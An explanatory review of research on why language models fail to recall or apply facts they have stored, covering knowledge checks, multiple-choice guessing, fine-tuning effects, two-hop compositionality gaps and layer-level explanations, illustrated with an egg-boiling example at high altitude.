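# Recall failures and application failures: why language models do not use facts they know

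## In what ways can a model fail to use a fact?

A language model learns facts from its training text and can state many of them when asked. But it may answer a direct question about a fact correctly and then give advice that ignores or contradicts it. Researchers studying this gap try to find where the failure occurs. The model may never have learned the fact, may have learned it but not recalled it, or may have recalled it but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

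In an invented case, a user has a sea-level recipe that calls for boiling an egg for eight minutes, and asks a model how to change it in La Paz, Bolivia. The egg needs longer there, because water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. La Paz lies at roughly 3,600 metres, where water boils at about 88 °C. Engineering ToolBox's *Water* gives 87.8 °C at 3,581 metres and 87.6 °C at 3,658 metres. Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation Guide* gives an example of a "3-minute" egg that may take five minutes at 5,000 feet, which is less than half the height of La Paz. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the cook has to lengthen the cooking time, and turning up the heat does not cook the food any faster.

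Three hypothetical models get this wrong in different ways. The first answers 100 °C when asked for the boiling point of water in La Paz, and it leaves the recipe at eight minutes. The second answers 88 °C when asked, but also leaves the recipe at eight minutes and never mentions altitude. The third begins its recipe by saying that water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz, then advises six minutes instead of eight.

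### Missing, unrecalled and misapplied facts

The reply of 100 °C suggests a *missing fact*, one that the model has not stored and so cannot produce however it is asked. But the same model might give the right figure when completing a page from a mountaineering handbook. The error would then be a *recall failure*, because the model had stored the fact but the direct question did not bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The paper concludes that many errors once attributed to missing knowledge are recall failures.

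A model can also fail at *recall in context*, which is bringing up a fact while solving a problem that does not ask for it. This happened with the second egg recipe. The user asked how many minutes to cook the egg and did not mention boiling points. The model answered eight minutes, an ordinary time for an egg, although it could have stated the fact that makes this answer wrong if asked for it.

The advice to boil the egg for six minutes is an *application failure* because the fact is in the text and the model still draws the wrong conclusion from it. But the model may lack a second fact, that an egg cooks more slowly in cooler water, in which case the error comes from missing knowledge rather than bad reasoning. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions derived from Korean examinations, guards against this confusion by listing in advance the rules, definitions and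 facts that a question requires, and how they relate to one another (for example, which is the principle and which the exception). Without such a list, the claim that a model had the knowledge it needed has no definite meaning.

An *execution failure* is an application failure in which the model has the right fact and the right plan but carries out a step incorrectly. For example, a model might write that water boils at 88 °C, decide to lengthen the eight minutes by half, and recommend ten minutes instead of twelve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. To test execution alone, the paper gives the model both the facts and the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, and each turn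 names the words to look up, so the model only has to keep a running total. Among models answering without intermediate steps, the best performer, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step. Its accuracy on the whole task still fell below 50% within 15 turns, so a model can evidently make mistakes on something it knows how to do.

Published studies classify these failures differently. Kim and colleagues use "knowledge failure" both for recalling a wrong fact and for never using the rule the question requires, so the model that says 100 °C and the model that says 88 °C but then doesn't use it would fall into one category. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts missing knowledge with "knowledge-deployment failure", which seems to cover both the recipe that overlooks altitude and the recipe that misuses it. Percentages of knowledge failures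 from different studies therefore cannot be compared without checking what each study counted.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model can draw a fact from its weights or from its prompt. *Parametric knowledge* is what training has stored in the weights, the numerical values that determine the model's output. The prompt is the text given to the model, which may include documents or instructions as well as the user's question. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that models need the prompt because their stored knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, but that they often ignore it when it conflicts with what they have stored.

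Researchers cannot look up a fact directly in a model's weights, so they usually define parametric knowledge by behaviour. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write code, splits a prompt into a context *c* and a query *q* and defines the parametric knowledge of a model *M* as its response to the query alone, *M*(*q*). This definition is easy to apply, but it does not quite suit the present question because it includes wrong answers and excludes stored facts that the query does not bring out. For example, a reply that water boils at 100 °C in La Paz would count as knowledge even if the model had stored the correct figure of 88 °C.

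A model's stored knowledge may also be inconsistent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between the prompt and the weights, between different passages of the prompt, and within the weights, where a model gives inconsistent answers to differently phrased questions. The recipe that ignores altitude seems similar to the last kind, because the model gives 88 °C when asked for the boiling point but answers a question about eggs as though it were 100 °C.

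A *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, connects the two routes. A model may write one because the prompt asks for it or because its developers trained it to, in which case the reasoning is usually called "thinking". *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the process as two draws from probability distributions. Given a question *x*, the model first samples reasoning *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*) and then an answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). Because the model produces *y* from text that includes *r*, a fact that it recalls from its weights and writes in *r* is then available in much the same way as a fact that the user typed in.

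Researchers can also read a chain of thought to diagnose the error, but it may not show whether the model recalled the boiling point or used it. Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, a test of reasoning about sound recordings, warn that a written explanation need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The model could have taken altitude into account without writing about it, or have written the sentence about 88 °C and then chosen a time for some other reason.

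### Why the difference matters and accuracy conceals it

An accuracy score counts only right answers, so all three egg recipes score zero. Three models could each get 60 out of 100 such problems right and miss the other forty for different reasons. One lacks the facts, one has them but overlooks them, and one brings them up every time but reasons badly. Kim and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues both start from the complaint that existing benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, don't distinguish these failures.

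Even a wrong reply to the direct question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next piece of text. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) notes that the correct answer can then be among the less likely continuations, and would sometimes appear if the testers sampled many replies. A model that answers 100 °C once may therefore still have 88 °C stored.

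A right answer also doesn't show whether the model used the fact. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question that spread on social media, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "Drive" is correct, since the car has to be there, but a model that simply favours driving in questions of this form will also say "drive". The answer to that one question can't show which reason produced it. Similarly, a model might say "boil it longer" because it used the fact that cooler water cooks an egg more slowly, or because it says "longer" whenever a city in the Andes is mentioned.

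The distinction matters to developers because each fault needs a different remedy. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model. For a recall failure, Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, point to post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial training on text) and to methods that work while the model is answering. One such method is to add "think step-by-step" to the prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports consistent gains from this, but they can be small, such as 1.1% and 1.3% for the model GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of factual questions. *Beyond Reasoning* uses a form of post-training called reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model when its own replies are correct. This adds no new facts and works only if the model gives the right reply at least occasionally, so it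 can't help when the fact is missing.

Fixing an application failure requires better reasoning. If a model treats a lower boiling point as a reason to cook food for less time, neither more articles about Bolivia nor a reminder of the boiling point will help.

Hu and colleagues gave models a biographical paragraph that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a detail that ruled one of them out. Many of the wrong choices came from models that had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. If a model can state a fact and still fail to use it, a correct answer on a quiz is only weak evidence that the model will act on that fact.

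### The conditions of a basic test

Researchers separate the failures by giving the model several versions of one problem and comparing the answers. Each version needs a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model's reply to the direct question would still be in the prompt when it gets the recipe question, and it could take the fact from there instead of from its weights. Wei and colleagues also keep the question, the answer options and the scoring the same across runs. Few studies use all of the following conditions, but together they make up the basic test.

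- The **knowledge check** asks for the fact itself: at what temperature does water boil in La Paz? It is there to rule out a missing fact before anyone interprets an error in the recipe. It should cover every fact that the problem depends on, including the elevation of La Paz and the effect of cooler water on an egg. The experiments in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) began in this way, by discarding every combined question for which the model could not recall each of the separate facts.

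- The **applied question** is the recipe request, with no mention of boiling points. It shows what the model does when it must find the fact for itself. An error here, after a correct knowledge check, can come from recall in context or from application, and this condition alone cannot settle which.

- In the **applied question after self-recall**, the prompt asks the model to write down any facts that bear on cooking in La Paz and then to answer. The purpose is to see whether the model can find the relevant fact once it has a reason to search. If it lists the boiling point and corrects the recipe, the trouble was probably recall. If it lists the boiling point and still advises six minutes, suspicion falls on application.

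- With the **applied question with the fact supplied**, the experimenter removes the need for recall by adding a sentence such as "Water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz." The sentence must stop short of the answer; if it said that eggs take longer there, nothing would remain to apply. Kim and colleagues go about this in two stages, supplying the facts and then, in a separate run, also the relations between them, and they prepare both without looking at the question. An error that survives is not always an application failure, because the model may have disregarded the sentence. *Task Matters* (2025) describes models that lean on stored knowledge even where the task requires them to follow the prompt.

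- The **matched control** replaces the supplied fact with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, form and position, for instance "Shops close at about 8 p.m. in La Paz." Wei and colleagues caution that supplying a rule may also change how the prompt works on the model or where its attention goes. Any extra sentence might do that. By subtracting the effect of the irrelevant sentence from the effect of the fact, as Li and colleagues do, the experimenter isolates the contribution of the content.

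- The last condition is a **version in which the fact does not apply**. Its purpose is to catch *over-application*, which is acting on a fact where it does not hold. Li and colleagues make the smallest edit that reverses the right answer, such as turning a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. For the egg, the experimenter could replace La Paz with a town on the coast. A harder version keeps La Paz and asks about meat roasted in an oven: Colorado State University Extension advises that altitude does not affect oven temperatures and that sea-level instructions still work. A model that lengthens the boiling time and leaves the roast alone has done more than react to the name of a high city.

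## How can one confirm that a model knows a fact?

The basic test depends on its knowledge check. If the check passes a fact the model lacks, a later mistake on the applied question will look like an application failure. If the check rejects a fact the model has stored, the experimenter discards a case that might have been a recall failure. The designer of a check has to decide whether the model answers freely or picks from a list, how many phrasings of the question to use, how often to ask each one, what share of the answers must be right, and whether the model may think first.

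### Guessing on a multiple-choice check

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because nobody has to judge whether "about 190 °F" counts as 88 °C. But a model can guess the right option, and even a modest number of lucky guesses distorts the result.

Suppose an experimenter checks 100 facts, of which the model knows 60, by asking one four-option question about each. The model answers correctly on all 60 known facts and guesses correctly on 10 of the other 40, so 70 facts pass. On the applied questions, the model is right 90% of the time when it knows the fact and 10% of the time when it doesn't. That makes 6 errors on the 60 known facts and 9 on the 10 lucky guesses, or 15 errors on 70 facts. The experimenter reports that the model fails to use 21% of the facts it knows. The true figure is 10%, and most of the 15 errors occur because the model doesn't know the fact.

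In general, let *K* be the number of known facts and *U* the number of unknown ones. Let *g* be the chance of passing the check by luck, *a* the accuracy on applied questions when the model has the fact, and *b* the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

apparent failure rate = [*K*(1 − *a*) + *Ug*(1 − *b*)] / (*K* + *Ug*).

The error grows with the number of unknown facts, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. With the same *a*, *b* and *g*, a model that knows 90 of the 100 facts appears to misuse 12% of them, and one that knows only 30 appears to misuse 39%, even though both are equally good at applying the facts they know.

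Requiring three independent correct answers lowers *g* from 1/4 to 1/64. On average, fewer than one of the 40 unknown facts then passes, and the apparent rate falls to about 11%. Independent answers are hard to get, however. A model that doesn't know when a bridge opened may choose 1987 every time because it seems the most plausible of the four dates. Asking three times then filters out no more guesses than asking once, and the rate stays at 21%. Shuffling the options corrects for a preference for the first position but not for a preference for 1987.

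Correct guesses are less common with free-form answers, but still possible. For example, a model that always says "Spanish" when asked for the official language of a Latin American country will usually be right.

### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues use one set of questions to check whether a model has stored a fact and another to check whether it can produce the fact when asked. Their test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models, from the small Gemma3-1B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, with thinking on and off.

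One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions test storage. Both give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one, the model continues the sentence. In the other, it answers a question about the missing name, because a chat model may continue the sentence sensibly without naming anyone.

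Another four questions test recall without the article. Two are *direct* questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are *reverse* questions, which ask for the band. One question of each type uses wording close to Wikipedia's, and the other is conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

A question is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact if it has more than one right answer, and reverse questions are especially likely to have this problem. For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have too, so a reverse question asking for the film also has to name the director. The researchers used a model with web search to find questions with more than one right answer, and dropped the whole fact if any of its questions failed this check. They then checked by hand 237 facts on which four strong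 models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade of a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that don't address the question, count for neither. A model that declines to answer seven times and is right once would therefore get a perfect grade. Such answers made up less than 5% of the total here, but the rule could matter more for a model that often declines when unsure.

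Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if at least one of the two storage questions has a grade above 0.5, and *known* if all four recall questions do. One success is enough to show storage because a model that completes the article correctly must have stored the name. Knowing a fact should mean more than being able to finish one familiar paragraph, so a single failure on the recall questions counts against it.

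The argument for "at least one" holds only if the model couldn't work out the name from the article. The researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the preceding text, and they turned thinking off during the storage questions so that the model couldn't reason out an answer. They also found that fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the storage questions seem to miss very little that the model can recall. The model could still have stored facts that none of the questions brings out.

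### The effect of phrasing, samples, threshold and thinking

Using WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and conversational wordings and found no significant difference in overall success rates. But two wordings can have the same success rate while failing on different facts, so an experimenter who needs to confirm that a model knows a particular fact still has reason to ask in several ways.

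The direction of the question mattered much more. For about half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not know without thinking, it failed only the reverse questions. Requiring correct answers to reverse questions may be too strict for an applied question. The user with the egg recipe needs the model to get from La Paz to 88 °C, and does not need it to name La Paz when given the temperature, which many other places share.

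Eight answers per question are enough to measure a model's overall performance. Across repeated random subsets of the answers, the share of facts passing a question was stable to within about half a percentage point. The result for a single fact is less certain. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers any of the four recall questions. It has a 94% chance of getting at least five of eight answers right on one question, but only a 79% chance of doing so on all four, so the fact would be classified as unknown about one time in five.

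The threshold of 0.5 means that a right answer is more likely than a wrong one. Raising it to 0.99 requires every gradable answer to be right. Even then, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors, so the conclusion that recall is the bigger problem doesn't depend on a lenient threshold.

Thinking should be off when the check is meant to establish that the model has stored the fact, as in WikiProfile. When the check comes before an applied question, thinking should be set the same way for both. Otherwise a model might pass the check with thinking on, then overlook the altitude in the recipe with thinking off. It would seem to have a problem with recall in context, when in fact it can't recall the boiling point at all without thinking.

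### The five knowledge profiles

Together, the answers place each fact in one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
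| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In an encoding failure, the model lacks the fact. The "recall failure" profile covers only facts that the model can't produce even with thinking, which is narrower than the term's ordinary meaning. A fact in the "recall with thinking" profile is also a recall failure in the ordinary sense when thinking is off. In the last profile, the model apparently infers the answer from other facts or makes an educated guess.

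Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, the two models failed to recall 25.8% and 33.7% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered more than half of these, and 40 to 65% across the models trained to think. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

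Larger Gemma3 models had far fewer missing facts, but a growing share of stored facts that they couldn't recall. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 90.7% from the least visited fifth. When answering without thinking, it recalled 77.8% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 52.9% in the second. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore poor evidence that a strong model lacks the fact.

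The researchers looked for facts that models had probably stored, and took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, so the figure of 95 to 98% is weak evidence about whether models have stored a company's internal rules or the details of a local bus service. The recall figures also depend heavily on the reverse questions. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83.0% of the facts it had encoded, so its recall failures fall from 33.7% of all the facts to about 16%. For Gemini-3-Pro, they fall from 25.8% to about 13%. Recall is still a larger problem than storage for both models, but by a smaller margin than when the reverse questions are included.

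### Recognition is easier than recall

Calderon and colleagues distinguish *recognition*, which is picking the correct fact from a set of alternatives, from recall, which is producing it without seeing any. On reverse questions about encoded facts, GPT-5 recognised the answer for 90.7% of facts and recalled it for 74.0%. On direct questions, it recognised 86.0% and recalled 83.0%. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the connection in both directions and that the "reversal curse", the trouble models have with a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned, is a failure of recall.

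A model can also recognise an answer by ruling out the others. The options for the bassist of Love and Money are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were both former members of Friends Again, so a model that knows that band's line-up can reject them without having stored Paterson's name. In the reverse version, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question already mentions as a different band. Clues like these may partly explain the high recognition scores.

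A multiple-choice check doesn't resemble the applied question, because someone asking for an egg recipe doesn't list four possible boiling points. A model that can recognise 88 °C as the boiling point but can't produce it will pass the check and fail on the recipe, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it could have stated the fact.

### Facts may depend on the task

The check described so far assumes that knowing a fact is a single state, which some questions reveal better than others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested that assumption by following the model OLMo-3-7B through its training. They used 230 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and six tasks: finishing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, picking the wrong answer from two, and judging whether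 a statement was true. Each task came in ten wordings. They counted a fact as retrieved when the model's average probability for the start of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6.

If all the tasks drew on one store of facts, a model that showed it knew a fact on one task should also show it on every other task it had already learned to do. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and task, the model did not do so by the expected point in training. A larger model with 32 billion parameters did no better, at 50.3%. These figures only measure whether the model showed the fact on time, so it may still have done so by the end of training.

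The tasks also differed in how well they predicted one another. Of the facts that had emerged on a task with options or on true-or-false judgements, only 3 to 42% appeared on time on another task, depending on the pair of tasks. That range excludes pairs in which the other task was true-or-false. For facts that had emerged on a task where the model had to produce the answer, the range was 40 to 90%. Success on a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence that the model can produce the fact, even when the model isn't guessing.

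For each combination of fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues then searched several finished models for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text) whose removal would lower accuracy on that combination alone. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing these components cut accuracy on the intended combination by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%.

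The tasks included two-step questions, such as one that names a landmark and asks for the official language of the country it stands in. A model may need different parts to answer "What is the official language of Egypt?" than to use the same fact as one step in a longer problem. This complicates the basic test, which checks knowledge with a plain question but tests application with a less direct one.

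The result is open to some doubt because the search rewarded sets of components whose removal left everything else intact, and so favored separation from the start. The researchers tested the sets on wordings kept out of the search, which makes an accidental result less likely. But the removed components may be part of the route by which a task reaches a fact, rather than a separate copy of the fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* also leaves open how many sets of components encode each fact, and it covers mainly well-known facts that the models could retrieve on every task.

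Experimenters can check the fact in more than one format, including one close to the applied question. For La Paz, they might ask for water's boiling point directly and also leave a blank for it in a recipe. Letting the model use a chain of thought may also help. In one model, removing the components for a task lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first, apparently because reasoning drew on components that serve other tasks.

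### Losing recall after fine-tuning

A model can pass a knowledge check and then fail it after further training on an unrelated subject. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four-option medical questions, using training answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions without answer options, the share of the model's replies that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Its score on multiple-choice questions about non-medical subjects rose slightly, from 64.82% to 65.51%.

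The two sets cover different facts, so the researchers also wrote multiple-choice versions of some of the TriviaQA questions. On these shared facts, free answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8% correct, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. An experimenter using only one format would have concluded either that the model had kept its knowledge or that it had lost a good deal of it, depending on the format.

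The free answers show that much of the loss was superficial. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model did not. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. One typical reply began correctly but continued into an explanation like those in the medical training data. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% of the 300 questions correctly. Exact matching had counted differences in style as lost knowledge, and a more tolerant grader would probably have found a much smaller drop.

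In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated the medical training while making the model imitate its original word predictions on general Wikipedia text, from which they had removed passages containing the test answers. The TriviaQA score rose from 43.95% to 51.62%. Since the added text did not supply the answers, this result also suggests that the model had kept them. Ordinary training on the same text instead lowered the score to 32.87%, so the added text alone can't explain the improvement.

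The training did not always preserve recognition, however. After the same medical training, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 64.75% to 49.03% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

A knowledge check is therefore valid only for the version of the model it was run on. A developer who fine-tunes a model has to run the check again, preferably with a few examples in the prompt to show the expected answer format. Otherwise, an error on an applied question may look like a failure to apply the fact when the new version can no longer produce it, or can produce it only in a form that the grader rejects.

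### How strict should the check be?

One could object that a strict check rules out recall failures by definition. If the model must give a fact correctly for every phrasing, in both directions and in eight attempts at each, only the facts it recalls most readily will pass, and those are also the facts it is least likely to overlook while solving a problem. A lax check instead lets through lucky guesses, which later look like application failures.

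Extending the earlier example shows both effects. Suppose the model recalls 40 of its 60 known facts readily and 20 with difficulty, and its accuracy on applied questions is 95% for the first group and 80% for the second. It makes 2 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, so the overall failure rate is still 10%. A check strict enough to pass only the first group gives a failure rate of 5%, while the single multiple-choice question gives 21%.

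The 5% is correct for the facts that the model recalls readily, and it misleads only if someone takes it to cover all the facts the model has stored. The 21% isn't correct for any group of known facts, so the strict check is safer for testing the claim that a model misapplies facts it can state.

Keeping only the facts that GPT-5 knew without thinking would change the sample. About 77% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages would remain, but only 48% of those from the least visited. The test would then provide little evidence about how the model handles obscure facts.

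An experimenter making claims about recall needs to keep the facts that the strict check rejects. Separate standards for "encoded" and "known" make this possible. A fact that the model can produce only when it sees the start of the Wikipedia article fails the strict standard for "known" but passes the generous one for "encoded", so it stays in the study as a fact that is stored but hard to recall.

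The experimenter can then report accuracy on the applied questions separately for facts that are known, only encoded, or neither. The last group gives an estimate of *b*, the accuracy without the fact. If the model also does well on this group, the applied questions probably don't depend on the facts.

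## Do models combine two facts they can state separately?

"Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is a *two-hop question* because answering it requires combining two facts. To answer from memory, a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula Mae Hardaway. Stevie Wonder is the *bridge entity*, the person who links the two facts. The question doesn't name him, so the model has to identify him. The example comes from *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM.

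Two-hop questions are among the simplest applied questions because they make clear which facts are needed, whereas the egg recipe requires the model to recognize that boiling points matter without any mention of them. To combine the facts, the model only has to identify the singer and then his mother. When a model knows both facts and still gets the answer wrong, the error is hard to attribute to missing knowledge or a difficult inference.

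### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge that each required two facts. The models consistently failed some of the combined questions even though they answered both component questions correctly. The paper also introduced *self-ask* prompting, in which the model writes out and answers the component questions before answering the original one.

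The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose component questions it answers correctly. Let *B* be the number of questions for which both component answers are right, and *F* the number of these for which the combined answer is wrong. Then

compositionality gap = *F* / *B*.

Suppose a model answers both parts correctly when asked separately for 60 of 100 two-hop questions, but fails 24 of those 60 two-hop questions. The gap is 24/60, or 40%. Dividing by all 100 questions gives 24%, but that figure depends on both how many facts the model knows and how well it combines them. A model that knew both parts of only 30 questions and failed 12 of them would have the same 40% gap, but dividing by all 100 questions would give 12%.

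Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions about real facts. The model answered 609 questions and both of their parts correctly. It got 420 questions wrong despite answering both parts correctly, and another 301 wrong along with at least one of their parts. The 420 failures are 41% of the 1,029 questions for which it got both parts right, but 58% of its 721 wrong answers.

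### Answers without written reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on newer models and a wider range of tasks. In one task, the model must get from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth, for example from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne to 1971. The prompt showed only ten pairs of titles and years, followed by a new title for the model to complete. On 18 such tasks, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combined examples whose parts it could solve, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

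Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *ImplicitHop*. They built questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They switched reasoning off and kept a question for a model only if it had answered every component question correctly. A model's error rate on the remaining questions is therefore its compositionality gap.

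| Source | Models, answering without written reasoning | Gap on two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% falling to 39% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% falling to 49% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | GPT-4o | 49% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 56% |
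| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 41% |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models | 36–63% |

Each study used different questions, and two of Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks involve antonyms and arithmetic rather than facts about the world, so the table isn't a ranking. Within a model family, larger models do better, but the improvement slows with size. Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, in the version trained to follow instructions, did no better than Llama 3 with 70 billion. The large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed more than a third of the questions. Their study doesn't cover closed models such as GPT or Claude.

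Models have more trouble combining longer chains of facts. Based on Liu and colleagues' counts, GPT-J's gap rises from 56% with two facts to 73% with three and 81% with four. Llama 3 8B's gap rises from 41% with two facts to 59% with three, and stays at 59% with four. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, no model answered more than 12% of the questions correctly when it had to combine four facts from memory, even though it knew each one.

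### Answers with written reasoning

A chain of thought splits a two-hop question into two single-hop questions. Once the model has written "Stevie Wonder", it only needs to name his mother, which the knowledge check has already shown it can do. The gap between stating the two facts separately and combining them should therefore almost disappear.

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two models that reason before answering with models of the same generation that don't. The gap was smaller in both reasoning models, but by very different amounts. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. The models in each pair may differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

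Some of the remaining errors may also come from how the answers were marked. In one task, the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and the researchers accepted only one answer. The opposite of "bogus" could be "authentic" or "genuine", but only *auténtico* counted as correct. A model that gave the Spanish word for "genuine" would add to the gap even though it had solved the problem.

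Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested whether a model can combine facts that are given in its prompt. They gave Gemma-3-27B two documents and a question that required both. One question was what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model had to find in one document that she was Shirley Temple, and in the other that Temple was chief of protocol. The documents were in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese, and the two were sometimes in different languages.

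Meng and colleagues report that compositional failures make up at most 18% of wrong answers, with the highest share when the questions and documents are all in Chinese. In most of its errors, the model also got at least one component question wrong. The 18% can't be compared directly with the roughly 40% in other studies, because it doesn't measure how often the model fails when it gets both component questions right.

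The researchers then tried to fix these failures by changing the prompt. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly. Giving it the component questions raised its score from 7.16% to 39.77% on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Because the researchers had picked questions that the model had failed, almost any change to the prompt would have led it to answer a few correctly. Still, supplying the component questions helped more than telling the model to think step by step, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in breaking the question down. In self-ask prompting, the model does this itself.

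### Finding the bridge entity too late

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates the *activations*, the numbers that represent what the model has computed so far at each word, and passes them to the next layer. A model that answers immediately must identify both Stevie Wonder and his mother in a single pass through the stack.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the point at which each name appears. They gave six models, with 32 to 80 layers, phrases to complete, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the activations at the word "Imagine" into another prompt, which led the model to describe what those activations represented. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the activations already contained the bridge entity.

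This happened in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had completed the phrase correctly. The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly.

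Biran and colleagues propose that the second lookup often starts too late. For example, the layers that can retrieve Yoko Ono as John Lennon's spouse might be in the first half of the model. If the model identifies Lennon only after those layers have run, the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. When asked directly about Lennon's spouse, the model answers correctly because his name is already in the question.

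To test this, the researchers took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue. This method, called *back-patching*, lets the model use its earlier layers again after it has found the bridge entity, without adding new information. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the cases where the model could state both component facts but failed on the combined phrase.

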